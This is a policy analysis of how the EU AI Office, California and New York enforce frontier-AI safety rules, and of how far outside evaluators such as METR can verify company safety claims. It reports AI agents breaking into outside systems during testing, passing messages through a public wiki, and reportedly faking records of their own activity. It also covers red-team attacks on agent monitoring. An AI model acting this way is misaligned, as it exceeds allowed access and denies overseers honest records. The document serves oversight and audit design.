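The Commission did not send a request to every leading developer in August, because it was already in close contact with some of them. Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office still prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues and expects them to continue alongside its formal powers. Informal talks are quicker, and engineers may speak more freely in them. But the specific fine for misleading answers applies to formal requests, so a company risks less by being vague in a dialogue.

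Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's choices in its first months will affect whether providers take the Code seriously. On that view, the office would be unwise to rely on informal talks for long.

### Whether companies reported the summer's incidents

The first serious test of the duty to report came in the summer of 2026, when models from several companies got into outside organisations' systems during testing.

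On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

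Euractiv, however, reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act. According to Reuters, a Commission official said on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission before their incidents became public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems.

Benifei and the official could both be right about what they knew, because incident reports are confidential and a member of parliament may hear of an incident only when a company announces it. It is also unclear whether "public" refers to OpenAI's announcement or Hugging Face's. If OpenAI had notified the Commission on 20 July, for example, that would have been a day before its own announcement but four days after Hugging Face's. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the Code's deadlines without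 knowing when it notified the Commission and when it realised that its models were involved.

The same uncertainty arose in September. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, to exchange messages. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report, but its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when. Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks. On 11 September, researchers published details of a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a library of software packages.

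The Commission therefore received at least some reports, but apparently needed more information. According to Uuk, it was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. Some of those incidents may not have been serious enough to require a report, in which case the companies could have followed the rules without giving the Commission a complete count.

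Outsiders are less able than the Commission to check the records. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, points out that almost everything known about the Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI. However, Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself, so at least one independent record existed.

### The dispute over testing

Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies about the attacks. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that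 new models were becoming harder to monitor.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the AI Act covers models that escape during tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the duty to report probably does not cover the attack. Lawyers have raised the same doubt about the Commission's wider investigation.

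There are good arguments on the other side. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance notes that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had duties for that model. The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test becomes a real-world one when a model breaks into another company's systems. OpenAI could reply that the phrase refers to deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and that it never intended this test to go outside the laboratory.

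If the exemption applies, the most alarming incidents of 2026 may have fallen outside the main European law on AI safety. Companies would also have less reason to report accidents during testing, when a warning would be most useful because the model might not be on the market yet.

The Commission had not made a formal decision by 6 December. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) also cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission takes that view and a company challenges it, the Court of Justice of the EU may have to decide how far the exemption goes.

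### Enforcement in California and New York

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both rely on attorneys general to sue for penalties, usually after something has gone wrong. Neither law lets a state run its own tests on a model.

California's Office of Emergency Services has no power under SB 53 to demand the test results behind the summaries it receives. Its yearly incident reports, which start in 2027, may contain little if even the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold.

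California's Attorney General does not appear to have sought any penalty under SB 53, and his November lawsuit against OpenAI relies mainly on older laws. But the lawsuit has made more information public than the reporting system has. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report most of the 80 or more losses of control that the complaint mentions.

New York can't bring a case under the RAISE Act until 1 January 2027. DIGIT will then have a register of large frontier developers. California has no such register, so officials there may not know which companies should be sending them reports. The RAISE Act does not give DIGIT the power to recall a registered company's model for being dangerous.

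Federal investigators can also ask for records. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has subpoenaed both companies for records on safety incidents. Investigators can use a subpoena to get internal documents that neither state law requires a company to publish or file, provided the company has kept them.

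### Staff, experts and tip-offs

Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 employees in June 2026, over 40 of them in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the office when its powers began. But critics were still complaining about the pace and resources of enforcement in October, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

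The safety unit's forty people could not check everything. Suppose a Model Report covers 30 evaluations, and an official wants to read 299 transcripts from each, enough for a 95% chance of finding a failure that occurs in 1% of runs. Reading all 8,970 transcripts at five minutes each would take one person about 750 hours, or 20 working weeks. If ten companies each released four such models a year, the reading alone would occupy about 18 people full time, close to half the unit.

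The AI Office could reduce this work by using software to flag suspicious transcripts, or by checking only the most important tests. Similarly, the Navy does not examine every weld record before it certifies a submarine. But a small sample works well only if companies can't predict which records the office will ask for.

The office can also call on outside expertise. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support the testing of models, Mätzler reports. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics, also advises the office. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that escape control, according to the European Commission.

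The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model if a majority of its members agree. The office must then decide within two weeks whether to use its powers. The experts serve part-time at most, and much of the information they need is in companies' confidential files. They can ask the Commission to request it for them, so they don't have to rely on published reports.

The public, downstream providers and whistleblowers can now report problems through three new channels, two for complaints and a confidential one for whistleblowers. A downstream provider can compare the documentation it receives with how the model behaves in its own product. An employee may know something that neither the documents nor a test of the model would reveal, for example that the company ran an evaluation ten times and reported only the best result.

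## How much do outside evaluators and auditors verify?

If a company runs a safety test ten times and reports only the best result, readers of its report can't tell. An outside evaluator with access to the company's systems might find the other nine runs, or repeat the test and get a different score. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice must use outside evaluators for their most capable models, with some exceptions. How much these evaluators can verify depends on what the company shows them. The company can also limit what the public learns by restricting what the evaluators publish.

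### What the Code of Practice requires

Appendix 3.5 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires independent evaluators, as well as the company, to test a model as part of the full risk assessment before its release. The evaluators need expertise in the particular danger and experience in testing models, and must keep confidential information secure.

The company must give these evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, this includes the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning, relevant training data, past test results and the model version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission.

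A company can go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The second is when it searched early, for which the Code's example is a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, the company must take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code doesn't say how much weight to give it. A company that offered poor terms might attract no evaluators and still meet the search condition. The AI Office could check for this by asking who answered the call and why the company turned them down.

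The company must either describe in its Model Report the access and resources it gave outside evaluators, or arrange for the evaluators to tell the AI Office themselves. The second option gives the Office better evidence, because a company has an incentive to describe its own cooperation favorably.

After a model's release, Measure 3.5 requires the company to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Access to the last of these would let evaluators test a model such as Anthropic's Fable without its extra safeguards. The company chooses the evaluators but must publish its selection criteria, and it may give fewer of them access to the less protected version. Models that count as similarly safe are also exempt from this measure.

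The same measure bars companies from retaliating against these evaluators, for example by suing them or closing their accounts. To keep this protection, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws, which can delay publication for up to 30 business days after the evaluator reports the flaw. Longer delays are allowed only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the danger.

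Appendix 3.5 contains no such time limit for evaluators who test a model before release. Their right to publish depends largely on their agreement with the company.

### Who counts as independent

The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. It doesn't specify when fees amount to financial dependence. An evaluator that earns 60% of its income from one developer, rather than 5%, may not survive losing that work after an unfavourable report.

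The AI Office is working on a scoring system for evaluators' qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, the feedback was positive overall, with some concerns. Participants suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office responded in a written report, which it describes as its current view and open to change.

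A score would give officials a common basis for judging evaluators, who are now chosen by the companies they evaluate. But the AI Office may find it awkward to score some of the best-known evaluators. METR, for example, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, also provides the Office with technical assistance.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. In these reports, which are separate from its system cards, Anthropic argues that the risks from its models are low. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about AI that automates research. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with this conclusion but did not think the report's evidence supported it.

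Some of that evidence came from a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, its wording and its coarse questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. Without that evidence, it would probably have disagreed.

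METR had much more access for its next review of the subject. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

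The researchers concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI doing some of the work.

One source of evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the interval.

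In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the overall figure was above 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

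At 1.97 times its old pace, a company would fall only 11 days short of making two years' progress in one year. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate for a figure of 1.97, but it made the acceleration sound smaller than it was in Anthropic's private numbers.

The difference mattered because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

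METR's later estimate of "about twice as fast" does not by itself prove the August statement wrong. The public report compared Anthropic's pace with what it would have been without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), while METR compared it with Anthropic's own earlier pace. If AI accounted for 80% of a doubling, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, still below 2. The stronger criticism is that Anthropic knew it was close to 2, and might be above it, but did not tell the public.

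### What readers still can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reports that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up.

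METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is far better than omitting evidence silently, because readers know which conclusions rest on evidence they can't see. They still can't judge whether METR interpreted that evidence well. Brinsa reports that METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety framework, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary.

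The evaluators could not check everything either. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, although METR received more access than it had expected. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's test scores for them. Some of its evidence was also quite weak. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight and estimated a twofold speedup for the company as a whole.

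People can also leave out important qualifications when they repeat a conclusion without its evidence. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks and used a baseline of 19 months. People outside Anthropic can use public test scores to measure the progress of its released models, but not of models it uses only internally.

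### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic now gives some METR staff access similar to its own employees'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices, though the company can still require them to redact sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It argues that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors or competitors. The company therefore wants evaluators to examine that information and report their conclusions.

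The AI Office calls this arrangement "embedded evaluation" and will hold a workshop on it in January 2027. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, dated 27 November 2026, the Office asks experts many of the questions that the METR case raises:

- Should evaluators see models that a company uses only internally, its training data and its incident records?
- On what grounds may a company redact or delay a report, and for how long?
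- Should the report state whether the missing material affects its conclusions?
- Should individual evaluators rotate between companies, or wait before taking a job at one they have assessed?

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But if companies can veto reviews, readers see only the ones that companies allow, so a run of favourable reviews is much less reassuring.

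### Proposals for making records checkable

The EU AI Act, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do not require a developer to have its safety records independently audited. Lawmakers in California and New York removed the audit clauses from earlier versions of their bills. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside "auditors or evaluators". A company could keep that pledge by having an outside evaluator test its model, without letting anyone inspect its records.

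**Graded audits.** One option is to label each audit with the level of assurance it provides. Financial auditors already distinguish between limited assurance, which comes mainly from asking questions and analysing figures, and reasonable assurance, which requires much more testing of the evidence. METR's work at Anthropic shows why AI audits need a similar distinction:

| METR's work | What the evaluators used | Problems they could find |
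|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report and nothing else | Weak arguments and missing evidence |
| Assessment of AI-accelerated research, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Differences between public claims and internal figures |
| Attacks on Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents, March 2026 | Three weeks of trying to defeat part of the system | Safeguards that don't work |

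Although a newspaper could describe any of the three as an independent review, the evaluators tested a safeguard directly only in the third. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did similar work at OpenAI in October 2026 and also found new weaknesses.

A label would help readers answer the fourth of the five questions, whether someone independent can see the record or repeat the test. The label should also show who chose the evidence, because if a company selects the files, an auditor can spend months reviewing them without seeing the problems recorded in other files.

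STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, mainly addresses whether a claim is specific. If a company has to report how many people or runs a test included, what happened to the missing ones and how it scored the rest, readers can spot some mistakes themselves. A similar rule for staff surveys would probably have exposed the missing answer in Anthropic's survey. Readers would still have to trust the company to report the data honestly.

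**Tamper-evident logs.** These address the third question, whether the company keeps the underlying record unaltered. The method uses secure hashes, the short codes that the Model Documentation Form suggests for identifying a model's files. For each new entry in a log, a computer calculates a hash from the entry and the previous hash:

hash₂ = H(hash₁, entry₂), then hash₃ = H(hash₂, entry₃), and so on

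Suppose a company logs its 400 virology transcripts this way and gives the AI Office the final hash on the day of the test. If someone later rewrites transcript 37, hashes 37 to 400 all change, and the last one no longer matches the Office's copy. The final hash can be as short as 32 bytes, so depositing it costs almost nothing. It also reveals no trade secrets or dangerous biology, because the Office can't reconstruct a transcript from it.

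The log shows only that nobody has changed the entries since the deposit. The entries could have been false from the start, which is a danger when AI agents can fake records of their own activity, as OpenAI's agents reportedly did in the Hugging Face attack. A company could also make several logs and deposit only the most favorable one.

Registering each test in advance would make that harder. Before each test, the company would tell the AI Office which version it would test, how many runs it planned and what result would count as a fail. This would also show whether the company had fixed the pass mark beforehand. A company could still run secret trials before registering, but an embedded evaluator or an employee might notice them.

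**Signed statements.** The fifth question is whether anyone is held responsible for a false record. Since 2002, US law has required the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to personally certify their financial reports. An AI law could require the same for safety reports, which would give executives a strong personal reason to ask how staff got the numbers.

The wording of the statement would matter a lot. An executive could honestly have signed Anthropic's August sentence that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of 2. A more useful statement would be: "This report includes our central estimate, every completed test run and any evidence we know of that points to a higher risk." An investigator could compare each part with the company's files.

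| Proposal | Question it mainly answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Graded audits | Can someone independent see the record or repeat the test? | The company may control access |
| Reporting standards | Is the claim specific? | The reported data may be false |
| Tamper-evident logs | Is the underlying record kept unaltered? | The original entries may be false or incomplete |
| Registering tests in advance | Was the pass mark fixed before the test? | The company may run trials beforehand |
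| Signed statements | Does anyone answer for a false record? | The statement may be too vague to be false |

The proposals work best together. For example, a signed promise that a report includes every test run is much easier to enforce if the company registered the tests and logged the results.

### Objections to outside audits

Companies have good reasons to keep some evidence from the public. For example, a transcript in which a model gives correct advice on growing a virus is dangerous to publish, even years later, so an evaluator or regulator has to read it on the public's behalf.

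Most trade secrets lose value over time. A method that would help a competitor today may be common knowledge in two years. A company could therefore agree to publish evidence it had redacted for commercial reasons after a fixed period, unless it could justify a longer delay. Readers would get the evidence too late to influence a release, but they could check whether the evaluator had judged it well and decide how much to trust the evaluator's next report.

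Regulators don't have to wait, but the Code requires a company to attach evaluators' reports to its Model Report only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. The AI Office might therefore at first receive a version with the same gaps. It could then use its formal powers to demand the missing evidence.

There are too few evaluators. METR's eleven-week assessment took about 27.5 person-weeks and covered one kind of risk at one company. If ten companies each needed a similar assessment twice a year for each of the Code's four main dangers, the 80 assessments would take 2,200 person-weeks, enough to occupy about 48 people full time. METR has about 35 employees, according to *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), and many of them do other work.

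Money is a smaller problem, at least for large developers. If each evaluator cost $400,000 a year, eight assessments would cost a company about $1.9 million, which is less than 0.4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. The company's staff would also spend time finding data and answering questions. A start-up could struggle with both, and the Code lets smaller companies ask the AI Office for help. Training enough evaluators would take years, however much companies paid.

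**Dependence on the company.** Gyges thinks METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens that may be worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of its funding, through a RAND Corporation programme, to a charity whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Most importantly, Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't remove its government supervisor.

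The results so far don't suggest that METR has been lenient with Anthropic. It publicly rejected the evidence in one risk report and said the company might have missed its own warning threshold in another. It also secured funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it probably doesn't need any company's goodwill to survive. But Gyges is right about the balance of power, because METR's criticism reached the public under terms Anthropic agreed to, and a less cooperative company could refuse those terms or choose a friendlier evaluator.

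A regulator could make evaluators less dependent on the companies they evaluate by assigning the evaluators itself and paying them from a fee on all large developers. A company that disliked an evaluator's findings could then neither replace the evaluator nor cut its pay. New York already charges large developers for DIGIT's costs.

AI auditors could certify paperwork without checking it properly, as the independent adviser did with the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft. A certificate might even make matters worse by discouraging others from checking. The best protection is for auditors to run their own tests, as METR did when it attacked the monitoring systems, and to publish enough detail for others to judge their work.

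In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that the enthusiasm for auditing is premature. She says that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, independent scientists could form their own views, and readers could tell careful evaluators from lenient ones.

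METR explained how it investigated the Hugging Face attack but did not release its code or the prompts it used for the analysis. Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. Readers of the assessment published in November are in a much weaker position because Anthropic withheld most of the best evidence, which it considered too valuable to competitors.

Cotra's argument is strongest for questions such as whether a model might resist human control, where an auditor has no accepted standard to apply. It is weaker for simpler facts that an auditor can establish without a theory of AI risk, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, counted a missing answer as a "no", or left nine of its ten results out of a report.
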